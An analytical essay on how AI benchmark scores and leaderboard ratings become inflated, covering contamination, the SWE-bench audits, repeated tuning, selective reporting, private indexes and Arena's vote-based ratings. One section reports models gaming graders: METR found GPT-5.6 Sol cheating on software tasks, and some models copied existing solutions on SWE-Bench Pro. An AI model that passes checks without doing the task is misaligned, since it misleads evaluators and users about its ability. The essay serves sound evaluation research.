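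Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the turning point can't be located in advance, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a limit on optimisation. Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm that finds the best setting for best-of-n and similar methods, but it needs examples with both proxy and true scores. The two positions are compatible, because the turning point is much easier to find with an independent measure of the goal, which leaderboard readers usually don't have.

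### How far the law reaches

These experiments on reward models are only indirect evidence about leaderboards. A reward model is a learned approximation that can be badly wrong about unfamiliar answers, while many benchmarks run the code a model writes or check its answer against a known solution. Optimisation can still exploit gaps in those checks, but the experiments don't show how often it does.

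Optimising a proxy often also improves what it is meant to measure. In the 2022 experiment, the gold model's scores for the answers rose to a peak, and a developer who stopped there would have gained from using an imperfect proxy. Training a model to solve more software tasks may likewise make it better at programming, even if its benchmark score improves by more than its ability does.

Competition over benchmarks has arguably driven real progress. A shared test lets researchers compare methods quickly, and a public ranking gives companies a reason to invest in the abilities it measures. Models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others, which wouldn't happen if developers had only tuned them to individual tests. This doesn't prove that competition caused the progress, since more computing power and data would have improved models anyway. Ulurmak and Kurban list many weaknesses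 of benchmarks but still call them indispensable.

A weak correlation between score and ability among the leading models doesn't prove harm either. Majka and El-Mhamdi call a case "benign" when the goal keeps improving while its correlation with the proxy fades. Suppose a score is the sum of ability and mismatch, which are independent and normally distributed with equal variances. The correlation between score and ability is then 0.71 across all models but only 0.30 among the top 1% by score, even though those models average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean in ability. The score is therefore useful for identifying a strong group but is a poor guide to the order within it.

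Goodhart's law also doesn't specify when, or at what score, a benchmark stops being useful. Without a second measure of the goal, people can say that optimisation has ruined any score that proves misleading and hasn't yet ruined any that doesn't. Because the law fits both results, it doesn't help a reader decide whether to trust a particular lead.

Goodhart's law may not be needed to explain a one-point lead. Two models whose developers had never seen the benchmark could finish a point apart because of chance, a different effort setting or the choice of weights. Optimising for a test distorts the gap between two models only if it inflates one score more than the other. If it inflates both by five points, the gap doesn't change. Showing that it distorted the gap requires evidence that a developer worked on that test in particular, and a fresh test of the same ability on which its model's lead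 shrinks by more than the ordinary mismatch between tests would explain.

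## How benchmark scores rise without matching ability

A model's benchmark score can rise by more than its ability. The training data may happen to contain the test's answers. A developer may train the model on similar tasks, tune it repeatedly against a public test, or publish only its best results. The model may also satisfy the grader without doing the task. For a leaderboard, what matters is how much this inflation differs between models:

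gap in scores = gap in ability + (inflation of A − inflation of B)

A difference of a single point in inflation is enough to create or hide a one-point lead.

### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's tasks or answers appear in a model's training data. It is often accidental, because developers train models on vast amounts of text and code from the web, where many benchmarks are posted along with solutions and discussions of them.

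Suppose a share e of the tasks was in the training data, and the model would have passed a share p of those tasks anyway. If having seen a task always leads to a pass, the score is too high by

e(1 − p)

Suppose a model would score 80% on a benchmark without contamination, but it saw 10% of the tasks in training and answers all of those correctly. Its score would be two points too high. If a rival model saw only half as many of the tasks, its score would be one point too high, and contamination would add one point to the gap.

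An outsider can look for contamination by prompting the model to complete a task's text or its official solution. A long word-for-word match is strong evidence of contamination, because a model is very unlikely to produce one by luck. If the model can't recite the solution, that proves little, since it may have learned something useful without being able to repeat it exactly.

Testers can also check for contamination by comparing a model's results on problems published before and after its training data ends. LiveCodeBench makes this possible for programming problems by recording their publication dates. A sharp drop in scores at the cutoff suggests contamination, unless the newer problems are also harder.

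Researchers who can search a model's training data can compare its scores on tasks that closely resemble that data with its scores on tasks that don't. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that did this for two widely used coding benchmarks. The gap in performance between the most and least similar problems was between 32% and 62.5%. Some of that gap may arise because common programming exercises are both easier and more likely to appear in training data. Outsiders can't run this check on most leading models because the developers don't publish the training data.

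### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, shows how contamination and faulty tests can combine. Each problem requires a change to an open-source project, and tests from that project determine whether the change counts as correct. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems and remove the unfair ones. It withdrew its support in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems explained the slow progress.

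The audit covered 138 problems, or 27.6% of the set, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't include, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Tests that reject correct solutions make models fail, so this choice concentrated the flawed problems in the audited group. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the flawed share of the full benchmark would be 16.4%. The audit would also miss most problems with the opposite fault, tests so lenient that wrong solutions pass, because o3 would mostly have solved those.

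Tests that require unstated details normally lower scores, but they have less effect on a model that has seen the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required an option that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and in its reasoning the model connected the option's name with a particular release of the software. Those 31 problems add 6.2 points to the model's score, although it may have solved some of them by lucky guesses.

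OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some problems. Because GPT-5 had the solutions, another AI model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. OpenAI published examples but not the number of problems each model could recall. The audit therefore shows that models from three companies had seen parts of the benchmark, but not which model benefited most from having seen them.

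OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a benchmark of longer tasks, but that recommendation lasted only five months. According to OpenAI's July audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter used the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts to flag 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these tasks, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

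OpenAI's summary figure of about 30% refers to the whole public set, unlike the 59.4% from February. The 30% figure may be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that passed the filter.

The pass rate suggests that something other than skill was involved. A score of 80.3% is about 587 tasks, but by OpenAI's two counts only 531 or 482 tasks were not broken, so the best model must have passed at least 56 or 105 broken ones. Some of these would have been easy to pass because their tests were too lenient. The agents put about 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark) in that category, and the engineers about 69 (9.4%). That leaves at least 26 passes by the agents' count and 36 by the engineers' on tasks with requirements that were hidden, vague or misleading. The model may have known the original solutions, or strong models may be good at guessing what a project's maintainers would have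 done.

Ganhotra points out that OpenAI did not publish either audit's verdicts on individual tasks. With those verdicts, anyone could recalculate the published scores using only the tasks judged sound and see whether the models' ranking changes.

### Training on similar tasks

A developer can raise a model's score without using the benchmark's own tasks, by writing or buying thousands of similar tasks in the same format and training the model on them. Much of the improvement may be real, so the score overstates ability only to the extent that the improvement doesn't carry over to the work the reader cares about.

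Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, show how much performance can depend on familiarity. They wrote 80 programming problems and asked five models to solve them in Python and JavaScript, then in five obscure languages. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, has far more projects tagged with Python than with any of the obscure languages, from 340 to more than 60,000 times as many, depending on the language. The best models solved every problem in Python. In the obscure languages, GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 11.2%, even though the models had full documentation. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the average by only 0.8 points.

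Python could be easier for the models even if none of the 80 problems was in their training data, so this is not evidence of contamination. The obscure languages are also hard by design. In one, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning, so a person who knows Python would struggle too. But the experiment does show that a perfect score in a familiar format can be very weak evidence of ability in an unfamiliar one.

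A fairer check uses new tasks of the same difficulty. GSM1k is a newly written counterpart to GSM8K, an older public set of school maths problems. Sharma and Chopra cite a 2024 study in which some models scored up to 8% lower on the new set. An outsider can't tell from such a drop whether a model had seen the old problems or only practised on similar ones. The drop also varied between models, which matters more for a leaderboard than its cause.

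### Repeated tuning against a public test

A developer can fit a model to a test without training on it, by checking the score after every change and keeping the changes that raise it. Some of those changes help only on that test's tasks.

An extreme example shows how far this can go. Suppose a test has 500 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers, and someone submits random guesses and sees only the total score each time. One strategy is to keep the best set of guesses. A cleverer one is to reverse every set that scored below 50%, so that all of them are slightly better than chance on this test, and then answer each question by majority vote. Each set is right on an average question with probability 0.5 + a, where

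a = 0.40/√n

and n is the number of questions. A majority vote over k sets then scores about Φ(2a√k), where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value.

| Submissions | Best single set | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 54% |
| 100 | 56% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 87% |

All of these answers would score 50% on new questions. The winner's curse explains the middle column. The last column is much worse because each submission reveals a little about the hidden answers, and the vote combines that information.

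No serious developer works like this. Most changes to a model have a reason behind them and also help on other tests, so each change usually inflates the score far less. But outsiders can't know how many times a developer ran a public benchmark before publishing a score. In practice, the way to check for inflation is to test the model on new tasks of the same kind. Leaderboard operators can also limit how often each developer may submit, or withhold some of the tasks until the end.

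### Selective reporting

A company can publish only accurate scores and still give a false picture, because it chooses which ones to publish. Suppose two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks, and the gaps between their scores have a standard deviation of four points. If one model's developer reports only the five benchmarks where that model did best against the other, the model's average lead will be about 4.9 points.

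Companies choose which benchmarks and comparisons to include in launch announcements. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 reported 73.1% on Expert-SWE, an internal coding benchmark, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It included no results for other companies' models and no description of what the benchmark contained. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 compared the model only with its predecessor on an internal coding test, and the coding-tool company Cursor led an announcement with scores on its own CursorBench. Nobody outside these companies can check the numbers, though this doesn't show that any company hid bad results.

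Companies also keep publishing scores that they have reason to doubt. OpenAI marked GPT-5.5's score on SWE-Bench Pro with the note that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". Anthropic said in a footnote that its checks had flagged some problems in three SWE-bench benchmarks as possibly memorised. Readers who see only the headline number will miss these notes.

An outsider can look for selective reporting by checking which benchmarks from a company's previous announcement are missing from the new one. A missing benchmark doesn't prove selective reporting, since OpenAI had good reasons to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified. Comparing the launch table with an independent leaderboard is more reliable. Artificial Analysis runs every leading model on all nine benchmarks in its index, so a developer can't leave out those where its model scores poorly. Developers can still choose which variant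 of a model to release, which is a bigger problem on leaderboards built on human votes.

### Passing the grader without doing the task

An automatic grader checks for evidence that a task is complete, such as passed tests or a file with the right contents. A model may find a way to produce that evidence without completing the task. This can happen even if the developer doesn't intend it, because training that rewards high scores can reinforce any behaviour that earns them.

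In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, showed how weak many benchmark graders were. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the team built a program to exploit flaws in eight benchmarks for AI agents. Without solving a single task, the program scored 100% on six of them, about 98% on GAIA, a test of general assistant work, and 73% on OSWorld, a test of computer use.

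The Berkeley result shows what those graders would accept, but not how often ordinary models exploit them. Some evidence suggests that they sometimes do. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied existing solutions instead of solving the tasks.

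METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and looked for cheating, which it defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. On METR's standard harness, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested. METR also estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts the attempts in which it cheated.

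| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task properly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data for several long tasks, which provide most of the information about a model with a long horizon.

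METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, but METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It believed that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. It also notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's report, although METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result.

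Cheating is a particular problem for rankings because some models cheat more than others. If the grader misses it, the model that cheats most gains the most. Operators can test a grader by submitting a program that does no useful work and checking that it scores zero. They can also publish two scores for each model, one counting suspicious attempts as failures and the other counting them as successes.

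To check for cheating, an outsider needs the full record of a model's attempts and has to read many of them. If a reviewer finds no cheating in 60 successful attempts picked at random, up to about 5% of all successes could still involve it. Lowering that limit to 1% requires reading about 300 attempts, more than most of the coding benchmarks in the Artificial Analysis index produce for one model.

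### Why rankings can survive inflated scores

Two checks from an earlier period of machine learning found that years of tuning against a public test did much less damage to its ranking than the example with 1,000 submissions suggests.

ImageNet was the standard test of image recognition in the 2010s, and researchers tuned their models against the same images for years. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but their ranking stayed largely the same. Each point of improvement on the old images typically came with at least a point of improvement on the new ones. Most of the drop therefore probably came from the new images being slightly harder, not from overfitting to the old ones.

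Entrants in Kaggle's machine-learning competitions often submit many times and see their scores on one part of the test data, while the final ranking depends on another part. A 2019 analysis of more than 100 competitions found little sign of substantial overfitting in most of them, and the scores entrants saw were generally a good guide to their final ones.

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, argues that a score measures performance on a particular set of data, and there is no reason to expect the same number on any other set. The ranking of models still holds as long as their scores all change by similar amounts. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes his description of benchmarks as "the mistake that made machine learning". He thinks they drove progress despite their unreliable scores because researchers mainly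 needed to know which method was better.

Most ImageNet entrants trained on the same set of images, so differences in their scores mainly reflected differences in method. Language model developers instead choose their own training data, which can include as much practice for a benchmark as they like. Hardt and his colleagues have proposed giving every model the same practice on a type of task before comparing them. This would remove much of the advantage of earlier preparation, but it requires access to the models' weights or a way to train them, which outsiders don't have for most leading models.

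Even where Hardt's argument holds, it gives much more reason to trust large gaps than small ones. Suppose inflation varies between models with a standard deviation of one point, independently of ability. The difference in inflation between two models then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points. A true one-point lead would appear as a deficit 24% of the time, while a true ten-point lead would almost never be reversed. If inflation had a standard deviation of two points, the one-point lead would be reversed 36% of the time.

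The retests don't contradict this, because whether a ranking holds overall depends mostly on models that were far apart. Twenty models form 190 pairs. If a retest swapped only first and second place, the other 189 pairs would keep their order and the overall agreement would look almost perfect, but a reader comparing the top two would still have been misled.

### A more private index and a wider gap

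Artificial Analysis has responded to these problems by relying more on tests that developers can't see. In September 2026, it doubled the private share of its index to 40%, which it said was meant to make the index harder for developers to game. Version 5 raised the share to 60% in October. Going by the labels in Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*, half the index's weight comes from four benchmarks with private tasks: AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, FrontierCode 2.0 and AA-Omniscience. The other 10% of the index comes from CritPt, the physics benchmark, which publishes its problems but withholds the solutions.

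The same update widened the gap between the leader and the best open model from 3 points to 12. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a Chinese news report on the launch, concluded that the new version had removed scores that came from optimising for public questions. If that is right, the earlier ranking made the open models look much closer to the leader than they were.

The individual results only partly fit this explanation. The best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI had announced as open but launched before its weights were available. It scored 46, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. Three benchmarks account for about 10 points of the 12-point gap.

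| Benchmark | Private | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | no | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | no | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | yes | 46% | 25.5% | 3.1 |

More than half of the gap therefore comes from two benchmarks that are not private. Version 4.3 already had about 45% of its weight on private tests or answers, counted in the same way. FrontierCode 2.0 accounts for the whole increase to 60% and for about three points of the gap. Closed models can also score poorly on private tests. On FrontierCode 2.0, Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7%, behind the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 28%.

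Over-tuning could still explain some of the change. Terminal-Bench-Science was new, so developers had little time to prepare for it, which made it almost as hard to train for as a private test. Version 5 also dropped older public benchmarks, such as SciCode, on which the open models' scores may have been inflated. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on the public Terminal-Bench 4.0 but did poorly on the private coding benchmark, which also fits this explanation.

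However, the new benchmarks also differ in difficulty and in the kind of work they test. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) shows that the best open models were already far behind on hard tests in April, when they trailed by only six points overall. The top three open models scored 43–46% on a harder terminal test, compared with 61% for GPT-5.5, and 4–12% on CritPt, compared with 27%. An index that gives such tests more weight will show a wider gap even if no developer has tuned a model to any of them.

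Epoch AI's Capabilities Index also suggests that the open models never quite matched the best closed ones. Since January 2026, they have trailed by an average of four months, or eight points on the index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. These points can't be compared with those of the Artificial Analysis index, but Epoch's index showed a lag without any switch to private tests.

A clean test would need two sets of tasks with the same type and difficulty, one public for a year and one private throughout. Over-tuning would then appear as

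(A's public score − A's private score) − (B's public score − B's private score)

Subtracting B's drop removes any remaining difference in difficulty that affects both models equally. But if the two models disagree on 20% of tasks, detecting a one-point difference in inflation with 80% power takes about 31,400 tasks in each set. With far fewer tasks, the method could still reveal inflation large enough to turn a 12-point gap into a three-point one, but not inflation that decides a one-point lead.

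### What private tests cost

A developer can't train on tasks it has never seen, and private tasks don't end up in training data through the web, but scores can still be inflated in other ways. Artificial Analysis publishes sample tasks for AA-Briefcase and part of AA-Omniscience, so developers know the format and can train on similar tasks. For CritPt, a company could pay physicists to solve the public problems and then train on the solutions. Testing a closed model also means sending the tasks to its developer's computers, so keeping them secret depends partly on how that company handles the data.

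Private tasks are harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI found the flaws in SWE-Bench Pro by examining its public tasks, but outsiders cannot examine the 132 tasks in FrontierCode 2.0. If FrontierCode's error rate were as high as SWE-Bench Pro's, about 40 of its tasks would be broken. Nothing in particular suggests the rate is that high, since Artificial Analysis describes grading with a detailed rubric as well as tests. Still, readers have to trust the benchmark's quality and its owner, Cognition, which sells AI coding tools.

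Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail and that private benchmarks meet the same standard. The trail would record how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain, and what the operator did to prevent leaks. It would also include a second score on the cleanest part of the benchmark. An operator can provide most of this without revealing the tasks. It can also let independent auditors inspect the tasks under a confidentiality agreement, or publish tasks after replacing them so that others can find the mistakes.

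If a model leads on both public and private tests of the same skill, over-tuning is unlikely to explain its lead. If it leads only on tests that have long been public, a buyer has good reason to try it and its rival on new tasks before paying more for it.

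## Leaderboards built on human votes

A leaderboard can let its users supply the questions instead of using fixed tasks. The best known is Arena, a company that began in 2023 as an academic project called Chatbot Arena and was later renamed LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. There is no answer key for developers to train on, but the ratings depend on what voters like and on which models a developer enters.

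### From votes to ratings

Counting wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for estimating skill from head-to-head results. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, give the formula. Each model i has a positive strength πᵢ, and

P(i beats j) = πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ)

A computer finds the model strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. If model A beats model B in 60% of votes, and B beats C in 60%, the odds are 1.5 to 1 in both cases. Multiplying them gives 2.25 to 1, so A should beat C in 69% of votes, even if voters have never compared the two.

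The published rating R is a logarithm of the strength, on the scale that chess uses:

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

Only the gap between two ratings matters. The table converts gaps into the share of votes the higher-rated model should win, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Rating gap | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 25 | 53.6% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
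| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |

On 22 November 2026, the main text ranking on Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes. Gemini 4 Carbon led with a rating of 1527, seven points above Gemini 4 Argon. With that lead, voters should prefer Carbon to Argon in about 51 of every 100 comparisons, a difference that few users would notice.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Arena had listed since February, was a point above Claude Fable 5.2, the leader of the Artificial Analysis index. One likely reason is that many everyday prompts are too easy to separate strong models.

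### How few votes decide a small lead

The precision of a rating depends mainly on how many votes that model has received, not on the total for the leaderboard. If a model wins about half of its N votes, its win rate has a standard error of 0.5/√N. Near an even split, one percentage point of win rate is worth about seven rating points, so

standard error of a rating ≈ 347/√N

With 10,000 votes, this is 3.5 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±7 points. Arena's published intervals are somewhat wider. Arena has given less weight to votes on frequent match-ups since July 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. This stops the most frequently shown models from dominating the results, but it increases the variance.

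Arena publishes a rank spread beside each rating, showing the best and worst rank the model could hold given all the models' confidence intervals. In one Arena ranking, two Google models lead with 1550 ± 13 (from 3,309 votes) and 1547 ± 7 (from 15,792 votes). Each could rank from first to third. A Meta model is third at 1533 ± 8 and could rank from first to seventh.

Rank spreads are conservative because they count two models as possibly equal whenever their intervals overlap. The intervals of the second and third models overlap by one point, but if the errors are independent, the 14-point gap between the models has a margin of only about ±11, so the second model is probably better.

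A small lead can depend on very few votes. In the same ranking, deleting about 30 of the leader's wins, or 1% of its votes, would erase its three-point lead. Arena's software and IT category had 3.1 million votes in November, and Gemini 4 Carbon led by one point (Arena, 2026). If 5,000 of those votes involved the leader, deleting 15 of its wins would produce a tie. This is because the lead is much smaller than its standard error, however many votes the category has in total. It isn't evidence that the votes are unreliable, since deleting 15 at random would hardly change anything. People can also vote dishonestly to promote a model, and Arena removes votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

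### The case for votes

*Chatbot Arena*, a presentation by project founders Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, calls human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". Benchmark designers have to guess what people will want from a model, while Arena's users ask their own questions. Users can also judge work that has no single correct answer, such as a difficult letter to a landlord, and they often know better than any grader whether the reply to their question was useful.

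Unlike AI graders, human voters also have no reason to favour a model that writes as they do. Arena found in a study that AI graders prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do.

New prompts arrive every day, which makes contamination harder, but many repeat earlier ones. Singh and colleagues found that about 20% of 197,217 conversations from November 2024 to April 2025 were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Arena now limits how often the most common prompts can count.

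The prompts are also a biased sample of what people need from AI. Singh and colleagues cite a set of 33,000 Arena conversations that includes dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. At the time of their study, Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded most work with long documents.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Arena's leaderboard. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* recounts that users were confused because the model they could download didn't seem better than models ranked below it. Arena's voters had seen a different version, which was "optimized for conversationality".

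Willison (2025) reproduced part of Arena's statement about the case. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was customised for human preference, and that Meta had not interpreted Arena's policy as Arena expected. Arena released more than 2,000 head-to-head results to the public, added the downloadable version to the site, and promised to update its rules.

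Surge AI gives an example of the customised version's output. When asked what time it was, the model replied with several bulleted options, bold text and emojis. One reply proves little about a model, and Surge AI has a commercial interest in criticising a free source of votes because it sells human-labelled data to AI developers. But the example fits Arena's own description.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026), lets developers show a score shortly before a model's release only if they confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical and make the model publicly available within two weeks. If the released model turns out to be different, Arena removes the score until it has tested the public version. Readers of any leaderboard can make a similar check by comparing the full name of the ranked version with that of the version on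 sale.

### Testing many variants and publishing the best

The Maverick case involved more than one customised model. Singh and colleagues, most of whom work at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on Arena, studied records of two million votes covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected 5,800 battles from early 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the period before Llama 4's release, and 10 from Google. These counts are approximate because the models' answers can be wrong.

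Arena put only publicly released models on its leaderboard, so a developer could test many variants, publish the best one's score and keep the rest secret. Even if all the variants are equally good, this raises the published rating, because the developer picks the score that benefited most from chance. This effect is known as the winner's curse.

Arena now requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model. A rating based on 1,000 votes has a standard error of about 11 points. If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring of 27 equally strong variants would be rated about 22 points too high on average, which is three times Gemini 4 Carbon's November lead.

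Singh and colleagues tested the effect on the real site by entering two identical copies of Cohere's model Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That's correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can choose between the two scores will publish the higher one.

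The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated variants whose true ratings differed. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in their summary, but about 50 points from 20 variants in their main text. Since testing more variants should increase the gain, the two figures can't both be right for the same simulation.

LMArena replied that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The standard-error formula gives about 14 points for 50 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each, so LMArena's estimate is reasonable if the gain comes only from luck.

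The effect of early luck on a model's score also shrinks as new votes arrive. If all votes count equally, a lucky excess of 22 points after the first 1,000 votes falls to about two points once the model has 10,000 votes.

Real differences between variants persist. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well enough on internal tests to be strong candidates for release. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. The 38-point gap is slightly larger than chance would normally produce.

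Arena sees this as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. It does help if Arena's voters want what a developer's other users want. If they don't, a company that tests 27 variants has more chances to match the voters' taste than a company that tests one.

The two sides also disagreed about whether all developers had the same opportunity to test models privately. Singh and colleagues said an unstated policy let developers test many variants privately and favoured a few companies, and they found no academic laboratory using it. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as capacity allowed. It also said that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

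The policy's passage on anonymous testing was public by April 2024, when Willison (2024) quoted it. But in its reply, Arena promised that a future version would state explicitly that developers may test several variants. A developer could have read the earlier policy without realising that this was allowed.

### What Arena changed and what it kept

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit each developer to a small number of variants, such as three at a time. Arena's April 2026 policy does neither, since developers may test several variants, subject to capacity, and receive the results privately. They can also withdraw an unreleased model before its test finishes, but they can't stop the test of a public model.

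In September 2025, Arena added a "preliminary" label for the scores of models that received votes before release. A score keeps the label until the public version has enough new votes. Readers can treat the label as a warning that the score may partly reflect luck, but the developer still benefits from having chosen the variant that voters liked best. Readers also can't see how many variants the developer tried.

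Outsiders can check other parts of the process because Arena makes its ranking software, *Arena-Rank*, freely available and releases some of its votes. Independent checks are valuable because Arena sells evaluations to AI developers, including companies whose models it ranks. This is a conflict of interest, though not evidence that Arena has favoured a customer.

### Who gets the data

Each battle also produces data that a developer can use for training. A developer that runs a model on its own servers receives every prompt Arena sends to that model. Singh and colleagues estimated each group's share of the data from the number of battles its models took part in.

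| Developers or models | Share of data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| 83 models with downloadable weights | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

LMArena objected that an earlier figure of 8.8% understated the share of open models, which it put at 40.9%. The 8.8% figure excludes models such as Llama, which have public weights but aren't fully open source. Adding the last two rows gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

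Much of the inequality came from how often Arena showed each model. On the busiest days, a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the maximum for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give users better answers, and that large companies have more of them. Private testing adds to the imbalance. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Under the 2026 policy, Arena still gives developers conversation data from their private tests.

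To find out whether this data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a seven-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of Arena conversations in the training data. They tested the copies on Arena-Hard, whose prompts come from Arena users, and had GPT-4o compare each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Arena share of training data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
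|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that training on Arena data raises a model's performance on Arena without making it more capable in general.

Arena objects that this experiment used no human votes, so it doesn't measure a gain on the actual leaderboard. Singh and colleagues note that Arena-Hard results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. But a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on Arena conversations.

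MMLU is also a weak test of whether the gain carries over to other work, because practice at conversation probably wouldn't teach a model many new facts. A stronger experiment would have people from outside Arena compare the three copies using their own questions. The data advantage is plausible, but its effect on the ratings will remain unknown until someone does that.

Retiring models can distort the ratings too. A retired model's rating comes from old prompts, while its former rivals continue to face new ones. Non-English prompts rose from 24% of the total in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. Singh and colleagues simulated four models whose strengths differed between two kinds of task. When they changed the mix of tasks and retired one model halfway through, the ranking changed. They also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the official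 list of retired models had only 47. Arena now keeps a public record of every model it retires.

### What voters reward besides correctness

Voters often can't check whether an answer is right, but they can see at once whether it looks thorough. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the leaderboard, introduced style control. It adjusts the ratings for four visible features: length, headers, bold text and lists. The method adds a term for each feature to the logarithm of the odds:

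log odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + γ₁ × difference in length + γ₂ × difference in headers + …

Here the strengths are logarithms, and they are estimated together with the γ values from all the votes. Suppose model A leads by 50 points and usually writes longer answers. If the extra length alone would win 55% of votes between otherwise equal models, it accounts for about 35 of the 50 points. The adjusted lead is then about 15 points, and A's expected share of votes falls from 57% to 52%.

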